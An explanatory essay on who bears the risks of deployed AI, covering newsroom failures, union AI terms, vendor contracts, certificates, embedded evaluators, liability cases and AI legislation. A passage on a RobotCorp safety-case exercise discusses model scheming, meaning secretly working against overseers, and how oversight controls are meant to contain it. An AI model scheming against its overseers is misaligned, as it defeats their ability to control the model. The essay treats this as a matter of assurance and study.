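On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had written an article attacking a person by name. The story contained AI-generated quotations attributed to a source who had never said them. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief called this a serious failure and said it had broken the site's written policy. The OECD's AI incident summary, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), names ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code as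 tools involved.

Ars Technica took the story down after only an hour and 42 minutes, according to the times MediaPost gives, and later published a retraction. Before the story went out, no one had compared the quotations with what the source had said. The site fired its senior AI reporter, who had co-written the story.

Firing someone may make other reporters more careful, but it doesn't help an editor spot the next invented quotation. An editor could ask reporters to attach a recording, email or link for every quotation, and then check a few at random. If a story has ten quotations and two are invented, checking three at random gives a 53% chance of finding at least one of them. A reporter who knew the editor would check some of the quotations might also check all ten.

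Punishment can't work in the same way at the Post. Some of its journalists said that a human colleague would be fired for the AI podcast's mistakes. But managers had approved the podcast knowing that it made such mistakes, so the check was needed on the decision to launch it.

### What journalists' unions can stop

Politico's contract with its journalists' union limited how managers could introduce AI. According to the union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), managers had to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing any AI tool that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

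Politico launched two AI tools without following these rules. One published live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage, with no human editing. The other generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, citing journalists' work, with no editorial review. Both produced factual errors. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract. After further negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries (NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

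Politico's managers said they respected the ruling but "must adapt quickly" because technology companies were competing for their readers. Their statement, which Ponsford prints in full, shows that they felt the same pressure to deploy early as companies in other industries.

The contract helped readers as well as journalists, because it required human oversight and held AI to the newsroom's ethical standards. But the process took more than 15 months, and the report tool seems to have stayed available in the meantime. Readers also could not start the process themselves. They depended on a union whose main duty is to its members, and which could trade the AI terms for higher pay. The notice requirement would not cover a tool that misled readers without affecting anyone's job.

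Most American newsrooms have less protection than this. About one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey that Columbia Journalism Review cites. Small local papers, where Russell and colleagues found the most AI-written text, are probably among the least likely to have a union.

### What writers and actors can stop

Hollywood's unions negotiate with all the major studios at once, so their terms cover much more of the industry. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won its first AI terms after a strike in 2023 and kept them in its 2026 agreement. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also extended its 2023 terms in 2026. The table draws on WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* for writers and the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) for actors.

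| What a studio wants to do | What the agreements require |
|---|---|
| **Make a writer use AI** | The writer can refuse |
| **Give a writer an AI-written script** | The studio must say so and treat the writer as the script's first writer |
| **Scan an actor to make a digital replica** | The actor's consent and a business reason |
| **Dub an actor into another language with a replica** | The actor's consent, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
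| **Cast a wholly AI-made performer in a human role** | Notice to the union and bargaining, with arbitration if the studio breaks the terms |
| **License past work to train a public AI model** | Notice to the union and a meeting if it asks |

Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* explains that writers can't stop a studio from generating a script and telling them to work from it, but their union's agreement with the studios removes much of the saving. Suppose a studio pays $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. If it could generate a first draft and hire a writer to fix it at the rewrite rate, it would save $60,000. Under the agreement, it has to pay the writer the full $100,000, so it saves nothing on the fee. Studios also have a reason to be cautious about AI, because American copyright law protects only human authorship. They can reject a writer's use of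 AI if it might weaken their copyright (Authors Guild).

Actors wanted a similar arrangement for AI-made performers, which the contract calls "synthetics". Their proposal, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after one such performer, Tilly Norwood, would have made a studio pay the union what a human actor would have earned. The studios refused, partly because they had not yet started using synthetics, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. They agreed instead not to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define that phrase. If a studio breaks these terms, an arbitrator can award more than a human actor would have earned.

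How well this deters studios depends on what they expect an arbitrator to decide. Suppose an actor would cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer $2,000. The tax would have raised the cost of the synthetic to $12,000, so the studio would hire the actor. Under the actual agreement, if the studio expects a 50% chance of having to pay $20,000 in damages, the synthetic also costs $12,000 on average. If it expects only a 30% chance, the synthetic costs $8,000 on average and is cheaper than the actor. Delay adds to the cost, since the union expects negotiation and any arbitration to take about a month.

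The unions won a right to some information about the use of training data, but no power to veto that use. The WGA contract requires a studio to give notice only when an unaffiliated company pays it for a licence and the resulting AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trained a model for its own use would not have to give notice under this clause, though the guild reserves the right to argue that training on writers' work is prohibited anyway.

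Writers approved their agreement with 90% of the vote (WGA (2026)). Actors approved theirs with 91%, on a turnout of 19% (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). Both agreements last until 2030, which is a long time to rely on terms written for the AI of early 2026. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* points out that the actors can't strike over AI before 2030.

These agreements protect audiences much less than Politico's contract did. A studio has to tell a writer that a script came from AI, but no provision in the table requires it to tell viewers. Disclosure to the audience matters less for fiction than for news, because a viewer who enjoys an AI-written comedy hasn't learned anything false about the world. Viewers may still care whether a performance is human, and the WGA has endorsed a bill in Congress to support standards for labelling AI content.

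### Customer, licensor and opponent

In December 2023 Axel Springer, which owns Politico, licensed its journalism to OpenAI in a deal that also let its publications use OpenAI's technology. The same month, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training models on its articles without permission. The case was still ongoing in October 2026, when the writers' and actors' unions filed briefs supporting the newspaper. The Times has meanwhile licensed articles to Amazon and given its own staff AI tools, which reportedly include a coding assistant from Microsoft.

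These relationships are compatible because they concern different things. The lawsuit is mainly about work that developers have already copied, while a licence sets a price for work they use in future. The tools save staff time, and a publisher that boycotted them would probably hurt itself more than the developer.

A lawsuit can also raise the price of a licence. Suppose a publisher has a 40% chance of winning $50 million in court and would spend $5 million on lawyers. Its claim is worth $15 million on average, so it has little reason to accept less for a deal that settles the case. Existing licences may also help publishers in court, because American judges consider whether copying harms the market for a work, and these deals suggest that developers will pay for training data. Judges have disagreed about whether the market for training licences counts.

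Publishers are still in a weak position when they negotiate separately. Suppose chatbots cost a publisher $10 million a year in lost advertising and a developer offers $4 million for a licence. If the publisher refuses, the developer's chatbot can answer most questions using rivals' articles, so the publisher loses the $10 million anyway. It is better off accepting, although publishers as a group might get more if they all refused. A publisher that accepts then relies on some income from a company that is taking its readers and that its reporters have to cover.

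## What purchase contracts and certificates can secure

Banks, hospitals and publishers get much of what they know about an AI product from its vendor. Due diligence means the checks a buyer makes on a vendor and its product before and after signing a contract. A buyer can do some of these checks alone, such as running the product on its own cases. The other checks depend on what the vendor discloses, what the contract requires the vendor to do and what outside auditors have examined.

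### The questionnaire

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that summarises patients' charts, and the vendor built it on another company's model. The purchase usually starts with a questionnaire. The *Guide to AI procurement* (2025), by the Australian law firm Allens, suggests asking what data the vendor used for training and testing, which parts of the product come from other companies, and who will watch for falling accuracy after launch. The hospital should also ask for documents. A test report shows what the vendor counted as an error and whose charts it used, which a "yes" to "Do you test for accuracy?" does not.

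A vendor may not know the answers to a buyer's questions. In an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the AI compliance lead at a software company describes giving customers a fact sheet on each AI feature. When a feature relies on another developer's model, the company passes on whatever information it can get from that developer. The compliance lead also complains that customers demand the paperwork of a high-risk system for tools that carry little risk. Vendors benefit from shorter questionnaires, but a hospital that sends 200 questions about a meeting scheduler will probably have less time to review a tool that summarizes patient charts.

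The vendor's questionnaire answers may also not bind it after both sides sign, if the contract replaces all earlier understandings about the service, as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* do. To guard against this, the hospital can attach the answers to the contract and have the vendor warrant that they are true.

### What standard terms offer

The table compares Anthropic's terms as of November 2026 with OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025. The OpenAI column also draws on the data processing addendum that OpenAI (2025) applied from January 2026 and on OpenAI's *Service Terms*. OpenAI has since reissued the main agreement, but *OpenAI Business Terms*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same liability cap and short window for leaving. Large customers can negotiate, and their contracts are rarely public, so the table shows only the terms a buyer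 gets without negotiating.

| What a buyer can ask for | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **No training on its data** | Yes | Yes, unless the customer agrees to it |
| **Accuracy on its task** | No promise | Only that the service matches its documentation |
| **Notice of model changes** | None in the main terms | Only if an update materially reduces functionality |
| **Logs** | None in the main terms | Enterprise administrators may have access |
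| **Incident reports** | No duty to report model faults in the main terms | Personal data breaches only |
| **Audit** | None in the main terms | Yearly security reports; limited data protection audits |
| **Indemnity** | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| **Liability cap** | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| **Exit** | Customer can leave at any time | After an uncorrected breach or a loss of functionality |

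The promise not to train on customers' data is the clearest of these, but a buyer can hardly verify it. The hospital could plant an invented patient in its charts and ask later models about her, but a model trained on that record may still not recall it. So the hospital relies on the contract and on auditors' reports about data handling. Both developers may use any feedback that customers choose to send, so staff shouldn't paste a chart into a complaint about a bad summary.

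Neither developer promises accurate output. Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether outputs suit their purpose and for warning their own users to check facts independently. Government testing doesn't provide this assurance either. Raconteur points out that Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models but doesn't assess how they will affect a particular organisation. A buyer that wants a promise of accuracy has to define accuracy in the contract, and Allens warns that ending a contract for breach may be difficult without clear, measurable requirements.

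The hospital might ask the vendor to agree that summaries will omit the allergy for at most one in 1,000 charts that record one. Each quarter, clinicians would check the summaries of 2,000 such charts, and the hospital could end the contract if they found five or more omissions. A vendor that only just met the standard would average two omissions per sample and fail about one quarter in 20 by chance. A vendor whose tool omitted allergies five times as often would fail 97% of the time.

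A system that passed this test could still change the following month. OpenAI has to notify customers only if an update materially reduces functionality, and a customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A bank that needs six weeks to validate a model couldn't finish in time. An update that makes a model better overall but worse at the bank's own task may not require notice. Customers who connect to a model through their own software can often keep using a specific version until the developer retires it.

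Vendors can also change their terms. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded revisions to OpenAI's service terms in June and September 2026, and the September revision added disclaimers for OpenAI's financial services products. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. A buyer can ask the vendor to freeze the terms until renewal, or at least to let the buyer leave without penalty if the terms get worse.

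To find out why a summary left out an allergy, the hospital needs a log of the chart, the summary, the model version and who read the summary. A log of staff activity may not include the model version. During a trial, the hospital can check whether its logs are enough by picking a summary from two weeks earlier and trying to reconstruct how the tool produced it.

The hospital also needs to know about errors that affect the vendor's other customers. OpenAI promises to report breaches of personal data "without undue delay", but that clause doesn't cover a faulty update that leaves out patients' allergies at another hospital. Allens recommends that contracts require notice of AI incidents and known hazards. Such a clause is hard to enforce because a customer may never learn of an incident that the vendor didn't report.

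OpenAI's standard terms give customers narrow audit rights. OpenAI will share independent auditors' reports on its security once a year. Where data protection law requires it, a customer may also inspect how OpenAI handles personal data, at most once a year and at the customer's own expense. In some cases, OpenAI may offer a summary of audit reports instead of an inspection. Neither right lets a customer examine how OpenAI tested the model.

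### Who bears a $1,000,000 loss

An indemnity is a promise by one party to a contract to pay certain losses the other incurs. Both developers will defend customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as claims that arise from combining the service with other companies' technology. That is useful to a publisher, but neither developer offers an indemnity for harm to a patient from a wrong summary. A company that builds an application on OpenAI's model must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to that application, so if the patient sued OpenAI, the hospital's vendor might have to pay. The liability caps don't apply to indemnities, including those that customers owe the developers.

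A liability cap is a contract term that limits how much a party can be made to pay. Suppose the hospital's vendor copies the developers' cap, the hospital pays $120,000 a year, and a faulty update costs the hospital $1,000,000. The hospital can recover at most $120,000, so it bears the other $880,000.

The hospital could easily recover less. The cap counts only fees already paid, so if the update came after two months at $10,000 a month, the cap would be $20,000. The hospital is probably also least prepared for a new system's errors in its first months. Both developers also exclude lost profits, so if $950,000 of the loss was profit from cancelled appointments, the hospital could claim only the remaining $50,000. It would first have to show that the vendor had broken the contract or was otherwise at fault, which is difficult if the vendor sold the tool "as is".

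A higher cap would add little to a vendor's average cost per customer, but the same faulty update could hit every customer at once. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year, covering the other $880,000 for one customer would cost the vendor $8,800 a year on average, or about 7% of the fee. If the update hit 1,000 customers like this hospital, the vendor would owe $1 billion instead of $120 million, and many vendors couldn't pay even the smaller sum.

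Most AI vendors limit what they promise in similar ways. According to figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, which Stanford's CodeX centre published in March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. Only 17% of the contracts included a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation, so OpenAI's limited promise was more than most vendors gave. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* lists such an exclusion for 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or 83%. That count relies on automated labels. It also includes companies that don't sell AI, which suggests that the exclusion is normal for online services in general.

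### Leaving or renewing

A buyer has the most influence before it signs and before it renews, when it can still choose another supplier. OpenAI requires at least 30 days' notice from a customer that doesn't want to renew, so the hospital should have fresh test results before that deadline. A customer that leaves early for any reason other than OpenAI's breach may owe the rest of any minimum spending it agreed to.

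Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice. Allens notes that replacing an AI system may take longer than replacing ordinary IT, and suggests asking the outgoing vendor for a longer period of help. The hospital should collect its prompts, test cases and logs before it leaves. OpenAI normally deletes customers' content within 30 days of the end of a contract, which protects patients' privacy but could destroy records the hospital needs if a patient sues a year later.

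### What certificates test

Few buyers can inspect a vendor themselves, so they often ask for a certificate or an audit report. Most British financial firms rely on vendors' assurance and contracts for the AI they buy. Three of the best-known forms of assurance are SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accountant assesses a vendor's controls against criteria from the AICPA, an accountants' association. The examination always covers security, such as who can get into a system and how the company responds to a break-in. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the reliability of its data processing. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months.

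A buyer should read the report itself, which lists the failures the accountant found and the systems they examined. Vendors can leave their subcontractors' controls out of the report, so the hospital's vendor could have a clean SOC 2 report that doesn't cover the developer whose model reads the charts. The accountant also examines only the company's controls and doesn't measure how often its summaries omit an allergy.

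ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has an AI policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on the public, and reviews its own work. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a vendor can be certified even if its product is inaccurate. Allens treats certification as additional assurance that doesn't replace the customer's own assessment.

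AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Certification combines a review of the vendor's controls with tests in which testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or invent facts. The vendor must have the tests repeated at least every quarter, which helps with products that change often. But the testers use their own scenarios, which may look nothing like the hospital's charts. The company earns more if more vendors want certificates, although insurers of certified agents lose money if the tests are too easy.

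### Evidence about the developer

A hospital may also want to know whether the developer of the model its vendor uses is careful about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check leading developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would look at the whole company, including AI systems that it uses only internally, and would state how much assurance their conclusions offer. The lowest of the four proposed levels of assurance matches the best practice when the paper was written. The highest, which isn't yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the developer.

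Brundage and colleagues expect four groups to want these audits. Customers could share one assessment of a developer instead of each doing their own, and could cite that assessment as evidence of reasonable care if something went wrong. Insurers could use audits to price AI risks that some of them now exclude from coverage. Investors would know more about the risks they were taking on, including the chance that one company's accident damages the whole industry. Governments could make an audit a condition of buying AI for uses such as health and defence.

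If 1,000 companies would each spend $20,000 investigating the same developer, a shared audit costing $2 million would save them $18 million. But no single customer would pay $2 million for it. The developer would probably have to, and an auditor who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and want strict independence rules and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They accept that customer demand may be too weak on its own, since some developers sell little to businesses and others may profit from cutting corners. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain business from the proposal.

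Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes its systems, and they describe the outside assessments of late 2025 as one-off snapshots. One remedy they propose is to place auditors inside the company with the same access as its staff.

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted versions of this in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently,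 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, the evaluators at both companies work under agreements with the company they assess.

Buyers can use these reports to judge how far to trust a developer's own account. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted from a related assessment most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so buyers have to trust METR's judgement on that evidence. The reports also concern risks from the developer's most capable systems, and an embedded evaluator won't know whether a hospital's summaries leave out allergies.

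### Conditions attached to a safety claim

A safety claim that holds for an AI developer may not hold for its customers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use such a claim on behalf of RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it.

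The argument didn't apply to RobotCorp because it concerned use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight of the model's work, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. An accident costing $50 million would have been consistent with Google DeepMind's claim but five times what RobotCorp could accept. The safety case itself had unresolved weaknesses. The team playing RobotCorp's staff narrowed the decision from using the agent to investing in better controls and evidence.

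Barrett and colleagues propose that developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, including "safety application conditions" that set out the assumptions behind the safety claim and what the customer must do for it to hold. Suppliers of railway, car and industrial equipment already provide similar documents. Developers would also describe known ways the model can fail and state which version of the model they tested, so that customers know when to check again. In the RobotCorp exercise, even a move from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical 2.6 would have suspended the agent's right to add code until the company had revalidated it.

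For the hospital's tool, the conditions might be that a clinician opens the allergy list before prescribing, that charts are in English and that the vendor hasn't changed the model version. The hospital could check whether each condition is met, but it can't do that with a general instruction to judge whether outputs are appropriate. A developer might write conditions so strict that almost no customer could meet them, and then blame the customer for any accident. A buyer would at least see the conditions before signing, and could refuse the product if its wards can't meet them.

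The exercise was small, with a team of four working for 12 weeks on an invented company. Barrett and colleagues knew of no developer that provides such documents. They expect that developers will soon be unable to argue that their most capable models can't cause harm. Any safety claim for those models would then depend more on the customer's controls.

### Ways round the process

Purchase contracts and certificates don't protect a hospital whose doctors paste notes into a chatbot on their own phones. Anthropic's business terms, for example, including the promise not to train on customers' content, don't apply to its consumer products, and their indemnity covers only paid use. The hospital also has no logs to examine if a chatbot's error reaches a patient.

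Blocking chatbots on the hospital's network doesn't stop staff from using them on their phones. Offering an approved tool that is about as good probably works better, since most staff want to save time and have no reason to prefer a riskier tool. The hospital could also ask staff which tools they use and promise not to punish honest answers. The replies would show which tasks the approved tool handles badly.

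Vendors can also add AI to software that a company has already bought, and Allens warns that they may do so without telling customers. Linear, which makes project-tracking software, openly announced an addendum on AI features in its *Terms update summary June 2026* (2026). The update also gave customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims and extended the liability caps to protect them as well as Linear. A customer that didn't read it would have missed both the AI terms and the new protections.

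A buyer can require that new AI features stay off until it approves them. If its existing contracts lack such a clause, data protection terms may give it some warning. OpenAI, for instance, has to announce any new subcontractor that will process customers' personal data, and customers have 30 days to object. If a hospital's scheduling software vendor has made a similar promise and adds an AI developer to its list of subcontractors, the hospital has a reason to ask what the software now does with patients' names. The hospital would get no warning if the vendor ran the model on its own servers or already used that developer for something else.

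## Who pays when deployed AI causes harm

A liability cap in a hospital's contract with an AI vendor determines how the two divide a loss. It doesn't bind the patient, who didn't sign the contract and can sue either of them if the law allows it. The law therefore determines how much of the cost of the harm falls on the firms that could have prevented it. That affects how careful they are, because a precaution saves a firm money only if it costs less than the losses it prevents for that firm.

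### When a test pays for itself

Suppose a bank is about to launch an AI system that would do its customers $1,000,000 of harm on average. A $300,000 test would reveal faults the bank could fix, cutting the expected harm to $400,000. The test costs half as much as the harm it prevents, so the bank and its customers together gain from it. But the bank runs the test only if it bears more than half of the harm. If it bears 60%, the test saves it $360,000, which is more than the test costs. If it bears 40%, the test saves it only $240,000, so it launches without testing.

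A firm can bear much less than that even when the law entitles every victim to full compensation. If half of the bank's customers never discover that the AI cost them money, and half of the rest decide that a claim isn't worth the trouble, the bank pays for a quarter of the harm.

The type of liability matters too. Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The bank's test meets that standard, so under negligence a bank that runs it owes nothing for the errors that remain. The table shows the bank's total cost, including the test.

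| Share of harm that customers claim for | No test | Test, strict liability | Test, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | $250,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| **40%** | $400,000 | $460,000 | $300,000 |
| **60%** | $600,000 | $540,000 | $300,000 |

At 40%, the bank skips the test under strict liability, where the threshold is 50%, but runs it under negligence, where the threshold is 30%. This assumes that nobody can tell which errors the test would have prevented, so a bank that skips it pays for all of them. If a court could tell, the bank would owe only the preventable $600,000, and the negligence threshold would rise to 50%. The court also has to know what the test would have cost and found, which is hard to determine when few firms run such tests.

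### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights to a grandmother's funeral. According to the site's chatbot, customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against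 another.

Courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision, but the tribunal applied the ordinary rule that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers. The award is too small to justify spending much on testing. If a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers and costs each C$650, the harm is C$650,000. If only ten of them bring a claim, the airline pays about C$8,000, including interest and fees. The bad publicity probably cost Air Canada more than the award.

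### The case against Workday

Air Canada was the deployer, but *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his application. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants for them. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. She also declined to dismiss a claim that the software rejects people for signs of disability, such as gaps in employment (Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). No court has decided whether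 the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

The current dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which the judge provisionally allowed to proceed collectively in May 2025. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer switches on and configures the features in question. The hearing on the age group is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

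That ruling could matter as much as who is legally responsible. If a claim is worth $20,000 and costs $50,000 to bring alone, almost nobody will bring one, and Workday will pay for very little of any harm. If 15,000 people share the cost, their claims are worth $300 million in total.

Employers still risk liability whatever happens to Workday. Sellers quotes a lawyer who says the federal agency for employment discrimination will hold an employer liable for its vendor's mistakes. In October 2026, Connecticut barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, Mills reports. But an employer can't easily examine a vendor's model, whereas Workday could test its software once for more than 11,500 customers. Making both liable gives each a reason to do the checks it is best placed to do.

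### Doctors and publishers

Malpractice law compares a doctor with a competent colleague in the same circumstances. A doctor who prescribes penicillin after reading an AI summary that omits the patient's allergy may be negligent if a competent colleague would have opened the chart. A doctor who dismisses a correct sepsis alert may also be negligent if a competent colleague would have examined the patient. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and a court could also find the hospital itself negligent for carelessly choosing or maintaining a tool.

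Few courts have ruled on such cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Half of them sided with the patient when AI had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when AI had flagged it and the radiologist had overruled the AI.

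Jurors like these would give radiologists a reason to follow up every flag. If an AI flags 100 scans and only five show a bleed, following them all up means 95 unnecessary investigations, some of which carry risks. A hospital that records how often the AI's flags are wrong would be better able to defend a radiologist who overruled one.

A publisher that prints a false and damaging statement can't escape liability by showing that AI wrote it. In the United States, private individuals usually have to prove that the publisher was negligent, and printing an AI-generated quotation without checking it would probably count as negligence. Public figures have to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, so they may get nothing for a merely careless error. American defamation law therefore gives newsrooms less reason to check quotations about politicians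 than about private citizens.

Developers can also defend themselves by pointing to their warnings about errors. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely described him to a journalist as an accused embezzler. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. A newspaper that printed the same claim as fact could hardly rely on OpenAI's warning. If anything, the warning would help the radio host show that the newspaper should have checked.

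### What European law requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on deployers as well as developers, and these duties start at different times. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which it had planned to apply from August of that year.

| Applies from | Uses covered | What a deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2025** | Banned practices, such as inferring employees' emotions in most workplaces | Stop |
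| **August 2026** | Deepfakes, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI made them |
| **December 2027** | High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs and report serious incidents |
| **August 2028** | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | The same |

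Deployers in the last two groups must keep logs for at least six months. Banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fine goes to the state, and the Act itself doesn't provide compensation for victims.

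A separate directive on compensation for defective products covers those that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one too difficult to prove. A contract can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

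Under the directive, a patient harmed by the hospital's summary tool could claim compensation from the vendor, and possibly from the developer whose model the vendor built in, without proving that either was careless. The hospital would count as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the tool. Otherwise its liability would still depend on national malpractice law. The directive does little for a rejected loan applicant, because it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. It also does little for someone defamed by an AI-written article.

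The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases like these, but withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 conversation with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, European Parliament member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal.

### Colorado and Congress

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect. The new version applies from 1 January 2027 and drops those three duties. Deployers will have to tell people when an automated system helps to decide on matters such as a job or a loan, explain decisions that go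 against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review. People can use these rights to challenge errors, but the new law doesn't require deployers to look for errors first.

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would change who pays by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor that states could build on. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

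Such a rule would clearly help a company if a bank's AI agent broke into its systems by mistake. It would less clearly help a patient whose allergy was left out of a summary, because the omission may not count as an action against the patient. The effect on the bank would depend on whether it also stayed fully liable. Suppose the bank in the earlier example bears 60% of the harm under strict liability, and a new law moves half of that to the developer. The bank then bears only 30%, so it stops running the test. That may not matter if the developer can fix the same faults in the model, but it does if only a test on the bank's own customers would reveal them.

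Other bills would divide the loss differently. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress, has separate sections on developers' liability, deployers' liability, and unfair contract terms that limit liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators want both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

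A 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead protect developers. As PYMNTS describes it, developers would be immune from liability when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish key design specifications and a model card (a description of what the model is for and how it performs). A doctor could use that information to decide when to trust the tool, but would bear more of the loss after a mistake. Congress has passed none of these bills, and they will lapse if it doesn't pass them by early January 2027.

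### What insurance changes

A firm can also buy insurance against the risk, which can weaken its incentive to prevent harm. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose the bank in the first example has to pay for all of the harm, but its insurance covers 90% of it. The $300,000 test would then save the bank only $60,000, so the bank wouldn't run it.

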